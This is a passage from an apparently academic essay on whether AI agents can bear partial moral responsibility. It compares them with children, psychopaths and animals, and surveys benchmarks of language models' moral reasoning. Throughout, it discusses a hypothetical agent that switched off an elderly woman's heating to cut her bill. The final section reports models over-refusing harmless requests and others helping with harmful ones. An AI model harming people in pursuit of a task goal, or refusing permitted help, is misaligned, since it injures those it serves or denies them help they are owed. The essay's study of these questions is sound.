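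A similar presumption for AI agents would treat an agent as incapable of responsibility unless somebody proved otherwise, but the parties would have different incentives. In a child's case, the prosecution tries to prove that the child understood, and the child's lawyer resists. In the case of the overnight agent, the developer might be most eager to prove that the agent knew what it was doing, since this could draw blame away from the company. The old woman's lawyers would then have to argue that the agent was incapable.

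A fixed age limit works for children because age is easy to check and children develop at roughly similar rates. AI systems have no equivalent to age, since a small model released this year may be much less capable than a large one from last year. Courts would have to test each system, which would bring back the problem of discretion. The committee reminds countries that the limit applies to a child's age at the time of the offence, not at the trial. Courts would likewise have to test the version of the overnight agent that was running when it acted, and its developer might have updated the model several times since then.

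### Reasoning matures before self-restraint

At 16, the grandson might spend a quiet afternoon thinking through what would happen if he turned off the heating, and decide against it. With three friends daring him to turn it off, he might not stop to think. Psychologists call the first kind of decision "cold" and the second "hot", and the abilities they depend on seem to mature at different ages.

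In 2009, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues published a study of more than 900 people aged 10 to 30. According to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, the study found that abilities such as memory and logical reasoning matured by about 16, while self-control and attention to the future did not fully mature until the twenties.

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, repeated the comparison with 5,404 people of the same ages in 11 countries, including China, Colombia, Kenya, Jordan, Sweden and the United States. They measured cognitive capacity with tests of working memory, verbal fluency and repeating digits backwards. They measured psychosocial maturity, which here mainly means self-restraint, with a questionnaire on resisting peer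 pressure and three tasks. In the first task, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. In the second, they gambled with decks of cards, some of which lose money over time. The third was a puzzle, and the researchers measured how long people waited before making their first move.

Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16, while psychosocial maturity rose steadily across the whole age range. They call this difference a "maturity gap" and suggest two legal ages. The lower one, perhaps 16, would cover decisions made without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion. The higher one, 18 or above, would apply when those pressures are likely to affect judgement.

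The gap in the averages is well supported, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular teenager. Age explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so many 16-year-olds must show more restraint than many 25-year-olds. In Jordan and Kenya, psychosocial maturity had no significant relationship with age, and in Colombia it declined after the mid-twenties. The researchers compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they grew up, so some of the differences might be due to generation rather than age.

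The results show that two capacities relevant to blame can develop separately, so a single score for "maturity" would hide something that matters to how we judge the grandson. They don't show that a 16-year-old understands morality as well as an adult does, because none of the tests measured moral understanding or concern for other people.

The tests themselves would be of little use for machines. Participants had to reverse at most eight digits, while a simple program can reverse eight thousand without being able to make sensible decisions. Reversing digits is a useful test for teenagers because people who do it well tend to reason well in other ways too. Abilities may not go together like this in an AI system, so each one needs its own test.

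### Less blame without full excuse

Courts can convict people of a crime and still treat them as less to blame than an ordinary adult. In *Less Guilty by Reason of Adolescence*, Steinberg and Scott identify three grounds on which criminal law reduces culpability: diminished ability to make decisions, coercion, and acting out of character. They argue that versions of all three apply to adolescents, who make worse decisions than adults, are less able to resist pressure, and have characters that are still forming.

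Their article was about the death penalty for juveniles. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody could be executed for a crime committed before the age of 18, partly because juveniles are less culpable. Christopher Simmons, who was 17 when he murdered a woman, was still guilty of murder and still went to prison for life. Three years earlier, in *Atkins v. Virginia*, the court had ruled out the death penalty for people with intellectual disabilities, who can also still be convicted and given long sentences.

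English courts can also reduce the offence itself. Suppose the old woman had died and the lodger had meant to kill her. A jury could convict him of manslaughter instead of murder, on the ground of diminished responsibility, if a recognised medical condition had substantially impaired his ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgement or control himself, and if this helped to explain the killing. Murder carries a compulsory life sentence, but a judge can choose the sentence for manslaughter and so take account of how badly impaired the lodger was.

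These rules combine thresholds with degrees. Impairment comes in degrees, but the jury must decide yes or no whether the lodger's impairment was "substantial". The judge can then give a longer or shorter sentence. Similarly, Simmons was above the threshold for a murder conviction but below the one for execution. The law therefore offers a precedent for treating someone as a moral agent who is less than fully to blame, without giving anyone a score for moral agency.

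Steinberg and Scott's three grounds fit the overnight agent only loosely. It may well make poor decisions in unfamiliar situations. It may also be easy to pressure, since an instruction to cut the bill at all costs might have made it ignore the old woman's health. But the point about character depends on the offender still maturing. We can hope that a cruel 16-year-old will become a kind adult, partly because he will come to regret what he did. If a later version of the agent behaves better, it will probably be because its developers changed it.

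### Psychopaths and the moral rules

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and impulsiveness. It is a better test case than childhood for the idea that someone could reason well about morality without being a full moral agent. Psychopaths are often intelligent adults who can state moral rules, yet many seriously violate them. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) describe this combination of normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour as a puzzle. However, the evidence on what psychopaths know is mixed.

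Much of that evidence comes from a task that psychologists designed for children. It tests whether someone can tell moral rules from conventional ones, an ability that Semler thinks is part of having moral concepts. The tester describes some bad behaviour and asks whether it would be all right if someone in authority allowed it. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that children as young as three say it would be fine to talk in class if the teacher allowed it, but not to hit someone or pull their hair.

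In 1995, the psychologist R. J. R. Blair reported that a small group of imprisoned psychopaths did not reliably distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths can't grasp what is special about moral wrongs and so shouldn't be blamed for them. But if the prisoners saw moral rules as mere conventions, they should have said that hitting was fine with permission. Instead, they tended to say that breaking either kind of rule was wrong, even with permission. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release.

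In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) changed the task so that offenders could not make themselves look good by calling every act wrong. They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of bad acts and told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they identified those acts. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

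Levy thinks the new version tests whether prisoners can work out which acts other people consider wrong, whereas Blair had asked prisoners for their own view. An anthropologist could do the same in a community whose morality she rejects. Knowing that exactly half the acts belonged in each group also helped. Levy points out that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in answers, as we might expect if prisoners were spotting a pattern in how others talk. Those who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist also did somewhat worse.

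The prisoners' answers show that they knew how people use the word "wrong", and Levy is right that someone can know this without believing that anything is wrong. But the experiment doesn't show that they lacked that belief either. Levy predicts that psychopaths would deny that some moral rules apply to them if researchers asked the right questions and gave them no reason to make a good impression. Until someone runs that test, we can say only that psychopaths usually know what other people consider wrong.

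Two other studies suggest that findings about psychopathy and morality depend on what researchers measure. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students read ten moral dilemmas and said whether it was acceptable to do something harmful for a greater benefit, and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The participants were students imagining what they would do, so the result is only weak evidence about how psychopaths behave. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, researchers gave criminal offenders moral decisions to make and found no meaningful link between those decisions and total psychopathy scores. They found links only when they looked separately at the four groups of traits that make up the score.

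### How much blame a psychopath deserves

Shoemaker thinks psychopaths are answerable for their judgements but not accountable. Levy also thinks we should blame them less, but his reason is that the blame someone deserves depends on the "content" of the act, meaning what the person intended and which facts they took to be relevant.

Suppose the lodger is a psychopath who knows that the old woman will suffer in the cold and ignores this. An ordinary lodger who did the same would be ignoring something he recognised as a strong reason to leave the heating on. On Levy's view, the psychopathic lodger has not dismissed the moral importance of her suffering, because he never saw it. He sees a rule that other people care about, much like a rule against parking on a double yellow line.

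Levy supports this by imagining a psychopath in a community with terrible rules, who breaks one of them by not bothering to help hunt down an escaped slave. We wouldn't condemn him for that. But from his point of view, breaking a good rule is no different, since in both cases he is ignoring something that matters only to other people. So Levy thinks his ignorance excuses him in both.

The comparison is less convincing than it looks. The psychopath in the slave-hunting community has done nothing wrong, which is enough to explain why we don't condemn him, whereas the lodger has hurt somebody. Some philosophers would say his complete disregard for her is the best reason to blame him. Levy's view implies that a man who can't see why cruelty matters deserves less blame than one who sees it and is cruel anyway. This is hard to accept when we think of the victim, though easier when we think of how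 the man became that way.

Levy's second argument concerns planning. Some psychopaths seem unable to imagine themselves in the past or the future. One prisoner told interviewers that he meant to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of them. Levy suggests that such people have little idea of what it is to live by plans, so they can't intend the special harm of wrecking someone else's plans. They can intend to cause pain, but only as an ordinary person might intend to hurt an animal. He accepts that this applies less to psychopaths who pursue careers successfully, and that they may deserve more blame.

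Psychopathy may be a continuum, and Levy says that a person's responsibility falls to the extent that these capacities are impaired, perhaps to zero in some cases. Ramplin and Ayob, in *Moral responsibility in psychopathy*, contrast two positions. On the exempting view, psychopaths can't function as moral agents at all. On the mitigating view, their impairment only reduces their responsibility. Levy's position is closer to the mitigating view for most psychopaths and to the exempting view for the most severely impaired.

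Shoemaker and Levy agree that full condemnation of psychopaths is inappropriate. They seem to disagree about how much a psychopath can answer for, which depends on what counts as access to the reasons against an act. The lodger can answer for his choice if it is enough to know that other people count suffering as a reason. But if he must see for himself why suffering counts, Levy's argument suggests that he can't, at least when the reason is another person's distress.

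### Why psychopaths resemble language models

A language model can usually tell a moral rule from a conventional one, explain why cold is dangerous for an old woman and say what a kind person would do. There is much less evidence that it cares. Young children are nearly the opposite. A four-year-old might cry to see his grandmother shivering but couldn't explain hypothermia. Teenagers reason better than they restrain themselves, but most of them care about other people. Of these groups, psychopaths are the closest to language models in this respect, because they reason competently but have little concern for others.

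Language models also resemble psychopaths in how they learn morality. According to *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, a child learns that hitting is bad by associating it with the victim's distress, which the child finds unpleasant, so hitting someone becomes unpleasant too. Psychopaths have severe difficulties with this kind of learning, so if they learn the rules at all, they presumably learn them another way. A language model also learns them another way, from huge amounts of text and from training that rewards some answers over others, without needing to witness anyone's distress.

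Levy's objection to the prison experiment therefore applies even more strongly to language models. A model that sorts bad acts correctly has shown that it has learned how people use moral words from text that contains them. Like the anthropologist, it could describe a moral code without accepting it. The students' answers suggest that researchers should also look at what an agent does, not just what it calls acceptable.

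The resemblance has limits. Psychopaths want things for themselves and sometimes hurt people to get them, while the overnight agent was trying to lower someone else's bill. Many psychopaths are also impulsive and plan badly, whereas an AI agent may plan well for hours. A language model that lacks concern need not be cruel or likely to deceive people for its own benefit, since it may have no interests of its own.

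We also do not know that the model lacks concern in the way a psychopath does. Researchers can compare a psychopath's emotional responses with other people's because they all have human brains and bodies. It is unclear what would count as an emotional response in a language model, or whether concern requires one. If concern only means giving other people's interests the right weight in decisions, a well-trained model could have more of it than the lodger does.

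If the parallel holds, neither side of the dispute supports blaming the agent fully. On Shoemaker's view, we could at most ask it to answer for its judgement. On Levy's view, its act would have little moral content, however well it described the rules. But deserving less blame wouldn't make the agent safer, just as a court that blames a violent psychopath less may still have good reason to keep him away from other people.

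### Where the comparison with machines fails

Children grow up, and this affects how adults treat them. The grandson's parents may scold him as though he were slightly more responsible than he is, because this helps him become responsible. They can also be lenient because they expect him to know better in a few years. Scolding the overnight agent doesn't serve this purpose unless the agent can learn from it, and many agents keep little or nothing from one task to the next.

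Children usually grow into full moral agents, and machines may not. This difference is a reason not to treat machines as children, but it doesn't show that they can't be partly responsible. An adult with an intellectual disability may never develop the capacities he lacks, and people still hold him responsible for some of what he does. Partial responsibility therefore doesn't depend on becoming a full moral agent later.

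Children, impaired adults and psychopaths are also moral patients. Much of the law on children exists to protect them as well as to judge them fairly. For example, when nobody can prove a child's age, the UN committee says courts should give the child the benefit of the doubt, since a wrongful conviction would do the child serious harm. Wrongly blaming a machine that has no interests wouldn't harm it, though it might harm people by letting the real culprit escape. So we can't copy the law's thresholds and assume they mark how much capacity responsibility requires.

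This too limits the precedents without defeating them, provided that a being can do wrong without being a moral patient. Semler takes no position on how moral agency and moral patiency are related, but she argues that a machine could in principle be a responsible moral agent without being conscious. She thinks its lack of consciousness would still keep it from filling certain roles in the moral community.

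The third and more damaging difference is that sanctions can affect all these people but might not affect the overnight agent. The grandson minds losing his tablet for a week, and a psychopath may hate prison without feeling any guilt. If the agent has nothing it minds losing, the precedent fails for punishment. *Roper* and *Atkins* limit how severely a court may punish someone, so they would have nothing to limit if no court could punish the agent. The precedent could still hold for practices that don't depend on sanctions, such as asking for reasons or saying that an act was wrong.

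No one seriously doubts that the grandson and the lodger have minds and act on their intentions, but it is unclear whether the overnight agent does. An English jury considers diminished responsibility only if the defendant would otherwise be guilty of murder, which requires an intention to kill or cause serious harm. The defence can only reduce the responsibility of someone who acted. The human cases therefore show that a being can be partly responsible, but not that the overnight agent is. Anyone who wanted to reduce the agent's blame on the model of diminished responsibility would first have to show that it formed an intention when it turned off the boiler.

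## Animals as a model for beings between tool and moral agent

Few people would blame a dog for pawing a control panel and switching off an old woman's heating. If the dog then lay down beside her and kept her warm, many would call it kind, and some would mean it literally. If an animal can act from kindness even though nobody can hold it responsible, then one part of moral agency can exist without the rest, and perhaps it could in a machine too.

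Rowlands (2012) opens *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, a summary of his book *Can Animals Be Moral?*, with an incident among elephants. Eleanor, the matriarch of one family, was dying and could not stand. Grace, a younger elephant from another family, carefully got her to her feet and tried to make her walk, but Eleanor fell again. Grace cried out, tried once more to lift her, and stayed beside her for an hour as night fell. If Grace were human, we would readily say that compassion moved her. Rowlands leaves her actual motive to scientists and argues only that nothing in the idea of a moral motive rules out compassion.

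### Patients, subjects and agents

Rowlands keeps the usual categories of moral patient and moral agent, and counts only responsible beings as agents. He adds the moral subject, a being that is at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations. Most philosophers assume that only agents can be subjects. Rowlands replies that a being's motives are separate from how others may judge it. If his wife had hypnotised him to long to mop the floor whenever she said "Rosebud", that longing would be his motive, but he would deserve no praise for mopping.

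Rowlands thinks animals could have moral motives through their emotions. He calls an emotion "morally laden" if it is misguided unless some moral claim is true. For example, if Smith is indignant that Jones snubbed him, his indignation is fitting only if she was wrong to do so. It is misguided if she snubbed him only because he had been insufferable. One can have such an emotion without being able to think the moral claim. Grace could be distressed by Eleanor's suffering without having the concept "bad". Semler's deontic agents, by contrast, need moral concepts that most animals lack.

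*Can Animals Be Moral?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews places the moral subject in a "netherworld" between agent and patient. But a moral subject isn't halfway between them on a scale, because Grace could be fully both a patient and a subject without being an agent to any degree.

### Whether a moral motive requires reflection

Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard hold that a being can behave morally only if it can step back from what it wants and ask whether to act on it. If an animal can't resist a feeling, we can't say that it ought to. On this view, an animal's feelings control what it does, and they are not moral motives, however much they resemble compassion.

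Rowlands answers with a character based on Prince Myshkin in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin helps people all his life because their suffering pains him and their happiness delights him, but he is unable to ask whether his feelings are the right ones. Rowlands then imagines an ideal judge, Marlow, who thinks each case through and almost always concludes that people should feel and do what Myshkin feels and does. They agree because of a reliable process in Myshkin's mind, not luck. Without his being aware of it, this process picks out what matters morally and produces the right feelings. Rowlands thinks it is then unreasonable to deny that moral reasons motivate Myshkin.

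Marlow can still examine his own motives, which Myshkin can't. Kantians think this gives him control over them. But Marlow's judgements about his motives have causes too, some of which he hardly notices. If he became a prison guard, he might start to approve of impulses that he would have rejected at home. Rowlands concludes that if Myshkin is at the mercy of his feelings, Marlow is equally at the mercy of his judgements about his own motives.

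This is a good argument that reflection doesn't guarantee control, but "equally" goes too far. Someone who can check a motive has an extra chance to catch a bad one, even if the check sometimes fails. Reflection could therefore increase a person's control without being what distinguishes moral from non-moral motives.

Rowlands still refuses to hold animals responsible. In *Animal Morality*, an interview on the philosophy website IAI, he calls it silly that medieval courts tried animals and executed the guilty ones. According to Ring's *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Rowlands's reason is that animals lack the understanding that responsibility requires. He can't easily appeal to control, since he has argued that reflection doesn't give Marlow any more control.

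Ring objects that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons but do not act for them. She also argues that he demands too much understanding for responsibility because he confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal that only some humans can aim at. Sorell, who debated Rowlands online, also holds that moral behaviour means acting for certain kinds of reason, but he denies that the agent must be able to describe its act in moral terms.

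### Empathy without reading minds

Helpful behaviour alone doesn't make an animal a moral subject, because responding to a need can look the same from outside as acting for a reason. In *Morality without mindreading*, Monsó cites an experiment in which ants reliably freed other ants from a snare. She thinks a chemical signal from the trapped ant probably triggered the rescue, with no feeling involved.

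Many philosophers would add that a moral being must be capable of mindreading, which means attributing mental states to others. *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers*, an earlier paper by Monsó, gives two reasons why people believe this. Mindreading lets a being reflect on its own motives, and it seems necessary for understanding that others have a welfare at all. If mindreading were required, few animals could count as moral subjects, because the evidence that animals can do it is limited, disputed and mostly about great apes and crows and their relatives. Rowlands's argument deals with the first reason, and Monsó answers the second with an imaginary dog called Higgins.

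Higgins sees Jane crying, becomes sad that she is crying, and goes to comfort her. He doesn't know that crying expresses a state of mind. Monsó says Higgins has "minimal moral empathy" if he can detect signs of distress, if detecting them reliably distresses him, if his distress is about hers, and if it includes an urge to approach and comfort her. A vacuum cleaner may also distress Higgins, but its noise has no moral importance, whereas crying is a fairly reliable sign of something morally important.

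The philosopher Shaun Nichols had objected that a creature like Higgins would experience Jane's crying as something like bad music, so leaving the room would suit him just as well as comforting her. Monsó replies that because Higgins's distress is about Jane, it may stay with him after he leaves. Mindreading doesn't guarantee help either, since people who understand suffering still change the channel when a tragic news story might spoil their dinner. Monsó concludes that empathy like Higgins's is possible, but takes no position on whether any real dog has it.

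### Hungry monkeys and trapped rats

Nichols's "bad music" is also a rival explanation of the best-known experiments. Monsó lists a 1964 study of monkeys by Masserman and colleagues among the evidence for something like moral behaviour in animals. An essay on the same philosophy website, IAI, describes a rhesus monkey that nearly starved after refusing food for twelve days, when taking it would have given another monkey an electric shock. The monkey's motive was strong, but it may have been concern for the other monkey, an inability to bear watching its reaction, or fear of being shocked itself. One case is also little evidence of how many monkeys would do the same.

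Monsó also cites 2011 experiments by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed trapped cage-mates. The rats may have opened the traps because they wanted company, not because they wanted to help. Researchers can test this by releasing the trapped rat where the free rat can't join it. If the free rat keeps opening the trap, a desire for company becomes a less likely explanation, although a rat that had already learned to open traps for company might continue out of habit.

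A rat that only wanted company would not have minimal moral empathy, because it would be responding to its own loneliness, not the other rat's distress. But a rat could have both motives, as a person may visit a friend in hospital partly because she is lonely herself. These experiments make it reasonable to take seriously the idea that some animals are moral subjects, but they do not show that compassion moved the monkey or the rats.

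### Dogs that hold one another to rules

In *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, Behdadi avoids some of this uncertainty by asking what animals do together. On this approach, a being is a moral agent if it takes part in a practice of holding others responsible and responding when they hold it responsible. Behdadi argues that dogs, wolves and their relatives do this when they play.

A dog invites another to play by crouching on its front legs with its hindquarters raised, which researchers call a play bow. Stronger dogs bite less hard than they could, and may roll over to let a weaker dog take the lead. In one observation, a dog called Jethro bit his playmate Zeke too hard. Zeke stopped playing, and Jethro bowed again, apparently to show that he hadn't meant it. Dogs avoid or chase off playmates that keep breaking the rules, but are gentle with puppies that break them. Behdadi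 sees these responses as counterparts to blame, apology and the allowance people make for children.

Behdadi argues that dogs probably care about the rules of play themselves and don't follow them only to avoid being bitten or shunned, since play rarely turns into fighting even when one dog is much bigger and has little to fear. However, the bigger dog would lose a playmate if it bit too hard, so it still has a selfish reason to be careful. The rules may also be more like those of a game. Footballers protest and apologise over a handball, although handling the ball isn't morally wrong. A rule against hurting one's playmate looks more like a moral rule, but it is hard to tell whether dogs treat it as one.

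Behdadi's approach allows for degrees of moral agency, because a person counts as a moral agent to the extent that they take part in a practice. It also makes agency relative to that practice. Jethro may be able to answer to Zeke for a bite, but not to the old woman for her heating, and Behdadi leaves open how far agency among dogs matters to human practices. An AI agent seems better placed to take part in human practices, since it can explain itself, apologise and accept criticism in the family's language. But Behdadi also requires participants to internalise norms, and a fluent apology from the overnight agent is not enough to show that it has done so. We still have to ask what motivates it.

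### Whether a machine could be a moral subject

Rowlands ends with three conditions for having moral reasons. The being must be sensitive to what makes a situation good or bad, a judge with a correct moral theory must approve of its responses, and a reliable mechanism must produce them. A smoke alarm seems to meet all three, since it responds to fire, any sensible judge would approve of the response, and the response isn't accidental. But the alarm has no emotion about anyone's danger, so Rowlands's account relies mainly on emotion to distinguish beings that have moral reasons from devices like this one.

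This makes the account harder for machines to satisfy than it first appears. Myshkin's moral processing ends in conscious feelings, although the processing itself is unconscious, which may suggest that a machine could do it. Monsó's account relies on feeling even more, since Higgins's sadness counts as moral partly because he experiences Jane's crying as something bad.

A machine counterpart would at least need an internal state that was about the old woman being cold and moved it to protect her, even if that meant doing less well at its assigned goal. If the overnight agent left the boiler on only because a setting forbade temperatures below 16°C, it would have no such state. It is less clear whether the state must also be felt. If Semler is right that desires need not be conscious, perhaps concern need not be either. Rowlands and Monsó describe felt emotions, so unfelt concern would extend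 their idea and need a separate argument.

Language models may have the reverse of an animal's abilities, which would make them more like psychopaths than dogs in this respect. Higgins can be moved by Jane's distress but can't think that it is bad. A language model can write that distress is bad, defend the claim against objections and apply it to situations no dog could understand, but it is doubtful that anything in the model functions as Higgins's sadness does.

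Explicit reasoning doesn't make up for a missing motive. Suppose the developers of the overnight agent made it check each plan for ethical problems before acting. This might well prevent some harm, but the check would also be a product of the agent's training. If that training had taught the agent to give bills more weight than cold rooms, it might approve the plan and add a well-written justification. Rowlands made the same point about Marlow, whose judgments about his motives are no freer from outside influence than the motives themselves.

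### Guide dogs and natures that people design

*Probing Networked Agency* (Balogh, 2019) describes John Sullins's comparison of robots to guide dogs. Sullins argues that a guide dog is a kind of technology, because people have bred and trained it for their own purposes. Yet people often praise the dog as well as its trainer. If a technology can share the credit, perhaps a robot that can reason and act on its reasons can share responsibility with its programmer. Balogh notes that Sullins does not fully endorse the comparison.

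She accepts that the dog has some responsibility, but denies that a robot can have any. A dog has a nature of its own that trainers can shape but not remove, while people design a machine's nature from the start. Even a machine that learns does so within limits its designers set. She also fears that if courts accepted the comparison, someone could hijack a spouse's self-driving car to kill them and then shift some of the blame to the car.

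Her evidence for the dog's independent nature is that dogs of one breed behave alike even when they grow up in different homes. But breeders created those breeds, often for their behaviour, so the similarity is partly a result of human design. Having a nature that nobody designed also isn't enough for responsibility, since a wasp has one and isn't responsible for what it does. It may not be necessary either, because if a laboratory built a puppy gene by gene and it grew up exactly like an ordinary guide dog, it would be strange to praise only the ordinary one.

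The comparison has a weakness that Balogh's objection does not address. People may praise a guide dog out of affection, or to encourage it to repeat what it did, without thinking that it deserves moral credit. Rowlands would say that the dog might act from concern for its owner and still not be responsible for guiding her safely. If so, the dog has no share of responsibility to which a robot's could be compared.

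### What owners' liability shows

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals. They accept some similarities, which the University of Bergen's *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals* lists as otherness, trainability, people's tendency to become attached to them, and the potential to help or harm. But they think the comparison misleads us about what we owe to robots, because animals suffer and robots do not.

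In *Are robots like animals?*, Danaher (2019) finds little argument for the confident claim that robots will never suffer. He thinks behaviour is the best evidence of feeling in any being, so a robot that behaved just like a sentient animal would deserve the same consideration. That standard could mislead us about language models, which learn from human writing about feelings and could describe pain convincingly without feeling any. Suffering bears directly on whether a machine is a moral patient, but it matters to moral agency only if moral motives have to be felt, as they do for Rowlands's subjects.

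The comparison is more useful for deciding who should pay for harm. If a horse breaks loose and wrecks a market, its owner is commonly liable if he was careless, and under strict liability even if he wasn't. In 2009, Schaerer and colleagues proposed treating owners of semi-autonomous machines similarly when they supervise the machines negligently. Owners of horses can't escape liability just because the animal moves by itself and surprises them. By the same reasoning, the daughter couldn't excuse herself merely by saying that she hadn't expected the agent to touch the boiler.

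But the owner's liability doesn't imply that the horse did wrong or was even slightly to blame. The owner pays for the damage whether the horse was spiteful, frightened or hungry. Bryant (2024) points out in *What If Animals Are Moral Agents?* that American courts and legislatures do not regard animals as legal persons. A rule that makes owners pay is therefore no sign that the law treats animals as partial agents.

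Johnson and Verdicchio also want people to be liable for the harm robots do, but their reason is that robots are unpredictable manufactured products. Danaher doubts their further claim that people fully understand how robots work, since large teams build them from existing parts and some of their software is opaque. His doubt applies even more strongly to language models, whose behaviour depends on parameters that no programmer wrote. Still, under a rule copied from animal law, the first person held liable would be the daughter, who could do little more than supervise the overnight agent. Because a horse has no manufacturer, such a rule might not cover the company that built and trained the agent.

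Danaher also argues that what we demand of animal owners depends partly on what we owe their animals. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull by radio, using electrodes he had implanted in its brain. Nobody requires dog owners to control their pets this way, probably because it would be cruel. If the overnight agent has no interests, no such concern prevents us from requiring its developer to restrict what it can do and to give the daughter a way to stop it at any moment.

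## What tests of AI models show about moral competence

If moral agency consists of several capacities, researchers should be able to test language models for some of them. The overnight agent needed at least four. It had to notice that the message about the old woman's weak chest mattered, infer from it that the boiler should stay on, reach the same conclusion however the daughter had worded the message, and then leave the boiler on.

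Most of the evidence concerns the first three. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and says his lab has mostly studied the ability. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that many tests don't measure even that ability, because they focus on whether a model's judgements match people's.

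### Noticing what matters

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. All of them read short moral cases, listed the morally relevant features, connected them with reasons and argued for a conclusion. Human judges then compared the answers without knowing who had written them. The models generally did better than the non-experts. In a second experiment, the researchers buried the relevant features in irrelevant detail, and the models did worse relative to people. Kilov and colleagues think existing tests may overestimate models' moral competence because their cases usually highlight the relevant features. But this first study used only twelve cases, and Lazar admits that the length and style of an answer often sway human judges.

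A larger test can't rely on human judges, and there is no agreed answer key. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) instead proposes checking whether a model picks out the same features of a case after changes that shouldn't matter morally. Lazar reports such a test on 1,000 cases. When the researchers added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript or distractions, the models still picked out much the same features. Only a very small model did badly. He concludes that the problem of noticing moral features in short texts looks basically solved, unless the test is too easy.

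A model that always overlooked the weak chest would do very well on a test of whether its answers stay the same, because such a test doesn't measure whether they are right. The test also uses cases that somebody has already written up, and Lazar says that anyone who summarizes a real situation in under 500 words has already picked out most of what is morally relevant. The overnight agent had to find one message among all the others without being told to look for anything morally relevant. Lazar suggests a more realistic test, based on logs of agents' work in which something morally important happened.

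### Reasoning about a dilemma

For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write criteria for grading responses to them. In one dilemma, a user asks whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a gesture of care. In another, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, which the experts weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). Another language model checks which criteria a response meets.

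Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. They marked each model's "thinking trace", the working it writes before answering, or a summary where the company keeps the original private. On average, the models satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, 52.7 per cent for identifying relevant considerations, and 47.9 per cent for weighing considerations against one another logically. The article's text gives somewhat lower averages than its table. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 26.9 per cent on logical weighing. In one case it did not recognise that pupils who rely too much on AI chess tutors may think less for themselves, and so do worse in their next tournament.

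These scores look poor, but it isn't clear what a good score would be. The benchmark has something close to a human baseline, although Lazar complains that it has none. Six experts wrote answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. Their best answers averaged 0.53 out of 1, and other experts, who argued for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. The comparison is rough, because the experts had a word limit and didn't choose which side to argue. Still, the models' scores don't show that they reason worse than philosophers if philosophers score poorly too.

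Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, add that someone can notice a consideration and still leave it out of an essay. They therefore had models write marking criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had, and measured how much of the content of the experts' criteria the models' criteria covered.

| Model | Experts' content covered by the model's criteria (%) | Score for the model's own answers (%) |
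|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models can list far more of the considerations that matter in a dilemma than their answers include. But LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered more of the experts' content than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though its answers scored 18 points lower. This suggests that either almost any model can list considerations easily or the measure is lenient. Either way, a model's list is weak evidence of how well it will use those considerations, and Zhu and Lazar accept that writing criteria and answering a dilemma are different tasks.

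They also found that 44 per cent of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about generality. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The models' criteria also contained more than twice as many unique considerations as the experts'. I put less weight on this count because GPT-5.4 helped to judge it and also scored highest.

### Consistency under rewording

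Irrelevant changes in wording can change a model's verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up. Zhu and Lazar mention two similar results. Shaw and colleagues found that incidental emotional context could shift models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases, and Cheung and colleagues reported amplified cognitive biases in models' moral decisions.

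These results are compatible with the finding that models notice the same features despite distractions. A model might list the weak chest every time, yet give it less weight when the daughter's message also complains at length about last winter's bill. Researchers who tested only what the model noticed would miss this change. An agent could also be consistent and still judge badly, for example by putting the bill ahead of the weak chest every time.

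### Acting on the verdict

Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali tested whether models would help people get round unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody. They also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both sorts at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok distinguished between them about as poorly, but it erred by helping with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini told the two sorts apart better, though every model leaned too far towards compliance.

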